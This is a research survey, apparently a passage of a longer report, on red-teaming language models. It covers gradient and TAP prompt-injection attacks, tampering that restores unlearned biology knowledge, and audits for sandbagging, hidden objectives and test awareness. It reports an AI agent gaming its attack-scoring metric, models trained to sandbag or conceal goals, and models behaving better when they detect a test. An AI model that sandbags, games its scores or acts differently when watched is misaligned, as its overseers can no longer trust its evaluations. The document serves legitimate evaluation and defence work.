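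The result also depends heavily on the attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. A team with only the weaker attacker model would have concluded that GCG was the better universal attack. With a separate search for each pair, TAP still did better, with a 36.6% success rate. Attacker models may also refuse to write attacks. At first, about 47% of outcomes with GPT-5-mini were empty or contained a refusal, and changes to the set-up reduced this to about 23%.

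TAP's evaluator also made many mistakes. On Qwen3-4B, it identified every successful injection, but only about 52% of the injections it marked as successful had worked. A better evaluator might therefore widen TAP's lead.

### Why GCG did worse

Hofer and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the loss changes so irregularly from one string of tokens to the next that a search following the gradient often gets stuck. Second, agents respond to what an injection means. Successful injections often claimed authority or presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. A language model can write such a message directly, while a program that swaps single tokens is unlikely to produce one.

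One test of the gradient's value replaced its shortlist of swaps with randomly chosen ones and kept the rest of GCG the same. On Qwen3-4B in two of the four environments, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. The test was too small to show that random swaps are better, but it gave no sign that the gradient helped.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, found much the same for jailbreaks. Their program makes random swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With the same number of evaluations on Llama-2-7B, a basic version succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

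Nurlanov and colleagues raised the success rate to about 80% by improving the loss and changing how the program chose its final attacks. The new version kept a varied set of candidates from the whole search and checked which ones produced harmful answers, rather than relying on the lowest loss. Better selection helped far more than gradients did, probably because a low loss doesn't always mean a successful jailbreak.

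These results don't show that a tester with only a chat window can do as well as one with the weights, because a search without gradients can still depend on token probabilities that a commercial product may not return. Nurlanov and colleagues' program requires grey-box access because it uses these probabilities to calculate the loss. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework that collects published attacks, lists the requirements of the search method separately from those of the loss.

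TAP is not always the better choice either. In the results that Nurlanov and colleagues compiled for Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on 7.3% of requests and GCG on 43.9%. Mehrotra and colleagues had found much the same. On that model, searching through tokens worked better than rewriting the request in ordinary language, whether or not the search used gradients.

GCG's attacks also did poorly on other developers' models. Hofer and colleagues tried injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven more models. Larger Qwen models followed the injections 22% to 36% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them less than 2% of the time, and the highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers note that developing the injections on several models at once, rather than just one, might have given better results.

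### Better gradient attacks

Researchers have improved GCG in several ways since 2023, when it was introduced. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a flaw in how GCG ranks swaps: a token can score well because it is far from the current one, even if it is in the wrong direction. Ranking swaps first by direction raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) replaces a single long search with several short ones and continues from the best results. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves time by predicting the gradient from the model's ordinary forward calculation instead of computing it at every step.

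The largest improvement comes from *Claudini* (2026). Researchers gave AI coding agents more than 30 earlier attack algorithms and had them develop better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best earlier method got it to label as safe 47.5% of a set of harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method reached 80%.

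The coding agents also developed attack algorithms by making small open models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection. The best one succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The algorithms also worked on the new model, but each attack still required access to that model's weights.

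Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas. This suggests that plain GCG understates what gradient attacks can do, so Hofer and colleagues' result is better evidence about GCG than about gradient attacks in general. It is uncertain whether the new algorithms would beat TAP on AgentDojo. The test on Meta-SecAlign required the model to print a single fixed word, which is easier than making an agent take an action with every detail correct, and *Claudini* compared its algorithms with other token searches, not with TAP.

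A team that uses AI agents to develop attacks should test the results on requests the agents haven't seen. Late in one run, Claude began to game the scoring, for instance by trying many random starting points. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new requests.

### What real attackers do

Many security practitioners doubt that gradient attacks matter much outside research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that companies have given little priority to defending against the sophisticated attacks in research papers. One case study covers 100 web pages that got past a detector of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

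Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after testing more than 100 AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. In one case, a model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. In another, the team combined several handwritten prompt injections to find a system's internal functions, run them and extract private user data. A gradient search on the model alone would have missed how these weaknesses worked together.

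Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. That is sensible advice for a company with a closed product and a limited budget. But the evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues predates GCG and covers what attackers have usually done, which may differ from what a determined attacker could do. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. However, an attacker who computed gradients privately might leave little evidence.

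Casper and colleagues give another reason to use white-box attacks, which is that they find failures people wouldn't think to look for. GCG often produces strings of unrelated words and symbols that no human tester would try and that TAP's attacker model is unlikely to write. A team that tested only readable prompts could miss the failures these strings cause.

This is a good reason to search through tokens but a weaker reason to insist on gradients, since random swaps guided by token probabilities also find unreadable strings. Such strings may be less dangerous to a live product than to the bare model because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, a filter for improbable text can easily catch them.

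A team testing a closed product can begin with handwritten attacks and TAP, and use token searches if the developer provides probabilities or weights. Gradient attacks deserve more attention when a model's weights are about to become public, because anyone who downloads the model will be able to run them. Those users can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so they won't have to rely on clever inputs.

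## Changing the model to find what prompts miss

A tester who holds a model's weights can change the model as well as the prompt. Researchers call it model tampering when changes to the weights or activations bring out behaviour that inputs alone did not. Tampering can reveal dangerous knowledge that no prompt in the test reached. Access to the model's internals can also help testers check whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

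### Fine-tuning, steering and probes

A tester can fine-tune the model briefly and repeat the test. If an ability that seemed absent appears after very little training, the model probably already had it, because learning a subject from scratch takes far more training.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In the simplest version, the tester runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averages the activations for each set at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, which roughly captures how the model represents the difference between the two sets. During a test, the tester adds a multiple of this vector to the activations to see whether the idea it represents affects the model's answers.

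Suppose a bank wants to know whether a language model that rates loan applicants relies on their gender. A black-box tester can swap "he" for "she" in the applications and compare the ratings, but the model might also infer gender from an applicant's job. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) removed or neutralised the explicit gender words, steered the model's internal representation of gender and measured how the ratings changed. They ran such tests on simulated credit scoring, court cases, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The models depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even in settings where swapping words had suggested little or no bias.

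Loan applicants don't deal with a steered model, so a result like this needs checking with ordinary inputs. When Cyberey and colleagues did this, rewording the inputs in a different way revealed bias that their original black-box test had missed.

A probe reads the activations without changing them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. With two activations and multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, activations of 2 and 1 score 2.0, while activations of −1 and 0.5 score −0.2. The tester chooses the multipliers so that, for example, dishonest statements score higher than honest ones, and then applies the probe to new answers. A high score suggests the activations contain information about dishonesty, but doesn't prove the model uses that information. Steering can test whether it does, because the answers should then change.

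### Unlearned knowledge that came back

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which they call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method's training and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. To study jailbreaks, they also used nine other versions of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

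The researchers attacked the models in eleven ways:

| Attacks through the input | Attacks that tamper with the model |
|---|---|
| GCG, the gradient-guided token search | Altering the embeddings |
| AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search | Altering the activations at a later layer |
| BEAST, a search guided by token probabilities | Pruning, which deletes the least important weights |
| A variant of PAIR, in which a language model writes and improves the attack | Fine-tuning on harmless text |
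| A handwritten prompt | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights |
| | Fine-tuning all the weights |

Each attack had to work on questions in general, because an attack that forced the right answer to a single question would have shown nothing about the model's knowledge.

Che and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25. The original Llama model scored 0.70. They gave each unlearned model an unlearning score, which rewards a drop on this test and penalises a drop in general ability:

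unlearning score = (drop on the hazardous test − drop in general ability) / (original score − score from guessing)

The best method was representation rerouting, which trains a model to turn its activations on hazardous topics into unrelated ones. It lowered the hazardous-biology score by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, so its unlearning score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96, where 1 is ideal. The attacks then gave these results:

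| Model and attack | Accuracy on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 0.70 |
| After representation rerouting, no attack | 0.26 |
| After representation rerouting, best input attack | 0.28 |
| After representation rerouting, best tampering attack | 0.66 |

The best input attack recovered about 5% of the lost accuracy, while the best tampering attack recovered about 91%. A team that ran only the five input attacks would probably have concluded that the model no longer knew the material.

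Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step is far too little to teach a model a field it doesn't know, so the unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. But the appendix lists some fine-tuning runs of 25 to 50 steps, so some of the highest scores may have taken more than 16 steps.

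One method, TAR, did resist. The model's accuracy was 0.28 without an attack and only 0.36 after the best tampering attack. But TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

For a model with public weights, the relevant figure is 0.66, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. Developers haven't always tested for such tampering. Che and colleagues point out that Meta didn't mention tampering when it described its red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their release.

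### Does resistance to tampering predict resistance to prompts?

Customers of a closed model usually can't change its weights, so a test that tampers with them is useful mainly for what it reveals about prompts. Che and colleagues argue that such a test can help estimate the damage from input attacks that nobody has tried yet. They reason that a model that withstands changes to its weights will probably withstand a clever new prompt too, and they compare the test to designing a building for several times the load it will carry.

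Their results on unlearning support this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the last two fine-tuning attacks in the table did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Results from tampering also helped predict how badly a model would do against the worst input attack. Predictions based on four input attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, which rose to 0.83 when some of the four were tampering attacks instead.

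The 64 out of 65 result is weaker evidence than it appears. All the models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most were successive snapshots from eight training runs, so the sample is closer to eight independent cases than to 65. Success on one biology test also only weakly predicted success on a different one from the UK institute.

The jailbreak results were less clear. Fine-tuning beat the five input attacks on eight of the nine models, but tampering success didn't clearly correlate with input-attack success, though a correlation is hard to establish with nine models. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. But tampering generally didn't do better than Cascade, so its success rate couldn't serve as an upper limit on Cascade's.

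No theorem guarantees the inference either. A prompt affects a model's answer only through the activations, so in principle some change to the activations could reproduce the effect of any prompt. But testers try only a few of the possible changes, so even if they find no harmful one, one may still exist, and so may a prompt with the same effect. Even the original Llama model, before any unlearning, scored higher under the best input attack (0.75) than under the best tampering attack (0.71).

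Tampering can also overstate the risk of a closed model. If a company offered the model with representation rerouting only through a chat window, users could have raised its accuracy to 0.28 with the attacks tested here. Reaching 0.66 required changing the model, which they couldn't do. The higher figure would matter if the company let customers fine-tune the model or if someone stole the weights. A good result under tampering is therefore reassuring about a closed model, but a bad one doesn't show whether any prompt would work. A report on such a model should give both figures and state which users could carry out each attack.

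### Audits that compared levels of access

Some researchers have tested the value of access more directly, by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit this. Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team with only API access failed.

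The failed team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of white-box access, though it is often taken as evidence for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of the success to samples of that data. A team with the data and only an API might have done well, but nobody tested that combination.

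*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tasks unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

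In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. Their judgment of a model counted as correct if they gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%.

| Model | What it did | Auditors' estimate, phase one | Auditors' estimate, phase two |
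|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one cybersecurity task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model in phase one and two models in phase two. They first recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained it to copy a weaker model's mistakes, so its transcripts looked innocent. The auditors changed their minds when fine-tuning on a single correct solution greatly raised Cedar's scores. They still found Yew suspicious, although it was a copy of a small model they already knew to be honest, with added layers that did nothing.

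More access also led to a new mistake. The auditors fine-tuned Oak on tasks where it wasn't sandbagging, saw no improvement on the cybersecurity task and decided that Oak was probably honest. They ran out of time to train it on the cybersecurity task itself. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct solution to that task, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

The probes had pointed to Cedar during phase one, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act. They had some reason not to, since Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes. Fine-tuning produced false alarms too, because it sometimes improved honest models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to know a model's full ability can train it on a correct example and measure the result, without deciding whether it was holding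 back.

The game had only one team of auditors, and phase two gave them more time as well as more access, so the improvement from one model to two is weak evidence by itself. Cedar's reversal is more convincing because it followed directly from fine-tuning. Real sandbagging might be harder to remove than a behaviour the red team had tied to a trigger.

AuditBench replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which made many more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or growing more cheerful over time. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second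 language model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

The white-box tools helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest ones, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

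These results are stronger evidence against current white-box tools than against white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often reached the agent, which then ignored or misread it, so a more capable investigator might do better. The best-performing tool also needs more access than most chat products give a customer, because it removes the chat format. Finally, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviours in deliberately, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

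*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), helps explain when a model's internals are worth reading. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car. Some models gave the true reason for their decisions, some gave none and some gave a false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradients that showed which facts influenced the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while most other white-box tools did not reliably improve it.

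How much access to a model's internals helps also depends on what the auditor is testing for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access, data and size. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access to internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with another. For detecting lies by language models, seeing one hidden layer helped the auditor a great deal, but seeing more layers added little.

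Black-box audits can fail completely when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that such audits detected a model's hidden loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom it favoured. If an auditor has to bargain for access, the evidence is strongest for requesting samples of the training data and permission to fine-tune the model. The evidence for requesting access to activations is weaker so far.

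### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A test can be misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in a share p of real uses, recognises a share q of tests and never fails when it recognises one. Its failure rate in testing is then p × (1 − q). If p is 1% and q is 90%, the model will fail in only 0.1% of tests, and a run of 300 tests will probably show no failures.

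A clean run is also weaker evidence, because the upper bound of about 1% after 300 clean, independent tries applies to p × (1 − q), not to p. If the model recognises 90% of tests (q = 90%), p, the failure rate in real use, could be as high as about 10%. If it recognises every test, clean tries put no upper bound on p, however many there are.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues more generally that a model that is safe everywhere and a model that is safe only under observation can give identical answers in every test. More or harder prompts don't distinguish them as long as something in the prompts, tools or formatting reveals that they are being tested.

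Developers have seen evaluation awareness in their own models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites 2026 system cards (developers' reports on a model and its test results) from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the paper, Anthropic's card describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

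Such remarks don't prove that the model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test. Steering provides better evidence because testers can use it to weaken the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes Anthropic doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, using scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. In some cases, the steered model was more likely to misbehave, so the ordinary test had made it look safer than it was. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the size and direction of the change in behaviour from this kind of steering varied between models.

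Testers can't rely on a model's answers to show whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then applied the probe to everyday conversations and to questions from a safety benchmark. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen benchmark question had a better than 70% chance of scoring as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation. But when a separate language model judged the written answers, it found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

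The benchmark questions differ from everyday conversation in subject and style, so the probe may partly have picked up those differences. Steering gives some evidence that the probe also picked up something about tests. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards the test-like side, the models wrote about being in a test more often.

More realistic tests should help, but they can't remove every clue that the model is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model with this information could identify such a task as a test, however realistic the details are.

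A team with the weights can run the same scenarios with and without steering the model to reduce its evaluation awareness. If the model misbehaves more when steered, the team should doubt a reassuring result from the unsteered run. But steering can also damage a model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths. So the team needs a control, such as steering by the same amount in a random direction. If that causes just as much misbehaviour, the change probably came from the disturbance and had little to do with the model's awareness of the test.

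## When a local copy is a fair stand-in for the live system

Steering, fine-tuning and gradient searches require a model's weights, which a team testing a live product may not have. The team can usually download an open-weight model and test that instead. How far the results apply to the product depends first on how the two models are related, and then on how closely the team reproduces the product's settings.

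In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) imagines a firm that has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model to answer questions, summarise documents and help new employees. The security team asks whether anyone has checked if it can be jailbroken. Aracan suggests running garak, a free scanner from Nvidia, on hardware the firm already owns.

### How the copy is related to the product

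| The chatbot runs | What a local test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same open weights | How the model answers and refuses, if the settings match | Whether the product's filters, tools and monitoring stop an attack |
| A fine-tuned version or sibling of the open model | Much of what the chatbot knows, and where it may be weak | How often the chatbot refuses |
| An unrelated closed model | Whether the test software works, and which attacks are worth trying | How often the chatbot fails |

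If the firm runs the open weights unchanged, the local copy is the same model. A jailbreak that works on the copy, under the chatbot's own system prompt and settings, exposes a weakness in the live model too, though a filter in the product may still block it. The firm can also install the entire chatbot, including its filters and document search, on a test machine. The test system then differs from the live one mostly in its monitoring and data.

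Many firms train the open model further, for example on their own support conversations. The original model is still good evidence of what the chatbot knows, because a little extra training rarely erases knowledge. It is weaker evidence of what the chatbot refuses, because refusals can weaken even when the training text is harmless. Che and colleagues included such training among their tampering attacks for this reason. Fine-tuning on one subject also changes answers on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on programming examples. After 42 training steps, a statistical test could usually tell the new model from the original by how each continued Wikipedia passages.

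A firm that has fine-tuned an open model has the new weights, so a team it hires should ask for them before testing on the original model instead. A sibling model, such as a smaller one from the same family, is a poorer substitute. Gao and colleagues compared the writing of 13 models and found that models from the same family usually wrote more alike than models of the same size. But similar writing doesn't guarantee similar refusals, since a developer can train each release to refuse different things.

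If the chatbot runs on a closed model, the local model is only a surrogate. Some attacks developed on it may transfer, but its failure rate is a poor guide to the product's. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) show how far apart such rates can be. Their company, Scale AI, sent 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to six models in September 2026. A language model judged each answer and marked it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

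A team that used the open model to predict a closed one would therefore expect about 814 violations, but the true number would be below 296 for any of the closed models and below 19 for the best two. Some of the gap may come from filters on the closed services, which a downloaded model lacks. A surrogate can also make a product look safer than it is, if the surrogate refuses a lot and the product's own fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

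### What the copy may lack or change

Even with identical weights, a local copy can behave differently from the chatbot:

| Difference | How it can change the results |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Can raise or lower the refusal rate, and can affect ability too |
| Filters | Without them, the copy gives harmful answers that the product would block |
| Tools and documents | Without them, testers can't see whether a planted instruction makes the chatbot send an email or leak a file |
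| Chat template | A wrong template can weaken refusals or garble the answers |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights changes some answers |
| Sampling settings | A lower temperature can hide occasional failures |
| Version | An older or newer release may refuse different requests |

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how a prompt can affect a model's measured ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a prompt from Z.ai that specifies how to lay out an answer. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower. A team that left it out could have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of skill.

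Testers can easily overlook the chat template, which adds special markers to a user's message to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Chat models are trained on conversations with these markers. Without them, the model may treat a request as text to continue, and its training to refuse may have less effect. The best tool in AuditBench used this effect by having models continue text outside the chat format. A tester who leaves out the template by accident will report a failure that the chatbot's users could not cause by typing into it.

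Numerical precision matters because hosts often store weights in fewer bits to save memory and money, a process called quantization. The rounding errors are small, but they can change which word is most likely when two are nearly tied. Suppose a model's two most likely opening words are "Sorry", with a logit of 5.02, and "Sure", with a logit of 5.00. If rounding lowers the first logit by 0.03, a model running at temperature zero switches from always opening with "Sorry" to always opening with "Sure". At temperature one, considering only these two words, the same rounding only lowers the chance of "Sorry" from 50.5% to 49.8%. A test at temperature zero can therefore exaggerate the effect of a small difference in precision. The copy should run at the precision the product uses, even when the team could run it at a higher one.

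The version can also be hard to establish. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that files labelled as the standard version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, held the weights of a different version. The files loaded normally and had the right size. The researchers found the error because two files that should have had different contents had the same content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that differs whenever the contents differ.

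Checking a download against the developer's published hash would not have caught this mistake, because the developer had published the wrong file. That check shows only that the file arrived intact and that nobody has replaced it. It is still worth doing, and recording the hash lets another team confirm later that it has the same weights.

### What a pretrained checkpoint can reveal

Developers of open models sometimes publish the pretrained checkpoint alongside the chat version. The checkpoint has not been trained to refuse, so it can help testers find out whether the weights contain dangerous knowledge, for example by asking it to complete a technical passage or answer multiple-choice questions. If it completes the passage correctly, the chat version probably has the same knowledge, even if it refuses to answer.

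A wrong answer is harder to interpret. A pretrained checkpoint continues text and may continue a question instead of answering it, so testers should put a few worked examples before the question. Post-training can also add skills, such as using tools, that the checkpoint doesn't have.

Testers can learn very little about the chatbot's refusals from the DeepSeek-V3-Base checkpoint. If the checkpoint complies with a request, that isn't evidence of a broken safeguard, and if it refuses, it may only be reproducing patterns in its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as stating that it trained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the checkpoint could reproduce a chatbot's apology without any refusal training.

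### Checking a hosted service against the published weights

If the firm runs the chatbot's model on its own machines, it can compare the hash of the installed weights with that of the local copy. Often another company hosts the model, and the firm knows only the model name on the host's price list. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that this name is the host's claim, without technical proof. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined seven hosting services and found that only Together AI disclosed quantization for individual deployments.

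Gao and colleagues developed a way to check the claim with ordinary queries. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Because answers to the same prompt vary, the tester compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.

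For two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which both have the same token. Let S(P, P) be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S(Q, Q) the average between two from the service, and S(P, Q) the average between one of each. The distance is

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

If the local copy and the service run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the local copy match at 24% of positions on average, two from the service match at 28%, and one from each match at 20%. Then D = 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.12. This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy.

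Chance alone will make D differ from zero, so the tester needs to know how large a difference to expect from chance. One way to find out is to pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the copy. About 5% of services that do match the copy will wrongly fail this test.

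In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models altered by quantization or watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It distinguished models from different families every time, but missed about a quarter of swaps within the Llama family, such as replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the 8-billion one.

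Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than $1. Every Perplexity service failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Its answers to the same prompt were also unusually similar, which could come from different sampling settings. Together AI's services passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.

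A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because at 77.4% power an altered service passes almost a quarter of the time. Running the test twice with fresh answers would cut this to about 5%, but would raise the chance of wrongly flagging an unaltered service from 5% to almost 10%.

The result also depends on the prompts. In the 2024 audit, programming tasks and general instructions exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages did. A red team should include in the comparison the kinds of requests it will use in its own test, since a service could match the weights on encyclopedia text and still handle harmful requests differently. The tester must also use the same system prompt and settings on both sides. Otherwise the test will detect a difference caused by the chatbot's system prompt, and the team will attribute it to the weights.

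### Newer checks

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), considers hosts that try to avoid detection by recognising test questions and using the advertised model for those, or by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Mixing models in this way is effective because D is proportional to the square of the share of requests sent to the cheaper model. If a host diverts one request in five, D is a twenty-fifth of what it would be under a complete swap, so the tester needs far more queries to notice.

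*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores the service's answer and ranks it among a batch of answers from the local copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so answers that keep landing near one end reveal a difference. The researchers tested the method on quantization, fine-tuning, jailbreaking and complete replacement. They also note that fingerprinting, which identifies a model by features of its answers, fails to detect a quantized substitute. A fingerprint can therefore confirm which model a chatbot runs, but not that the weights are unaltered.

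*Token Arena* (2026) compares token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts and gives each service a score out of 100. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, one from 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. The reference is normally the developer's own service, so a high score shows agreement with that service, not necessarily with the published files. The method also needs grey-box access.

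A single comparison before the test won't reveal a later change to the live system. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that samples a service every hour. The researchers made five kinds of change to a model they were hosting. The monitor caught four at its next sample, but took 18 samples to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A short red-team exercise could end before a change like that was detected.

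*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to resellers of closed models, using the official service as the reference. The prompts included two sets of harmful requests, so this audit is closer to red teaming than the original. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

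None of these methods can show why a service differs. A host might have rounded the weights, changed the sampling software or swapped the model, and the answers could look much the same in each case. *Silent Updates* suggests the simpler remedy of having hosts publish the hash of the weights they serve, so that evaluators could check whether a service still runs the exact files they tested.

### Benefits and hardware costs

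A local copy has no rate limit beyond the speed of the hardware, so the team can search for rare failures that would take weeks to find through a commercial account. Nobody else can change or withdraw a model that the team runs itself, which the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists among the benefits of open models.

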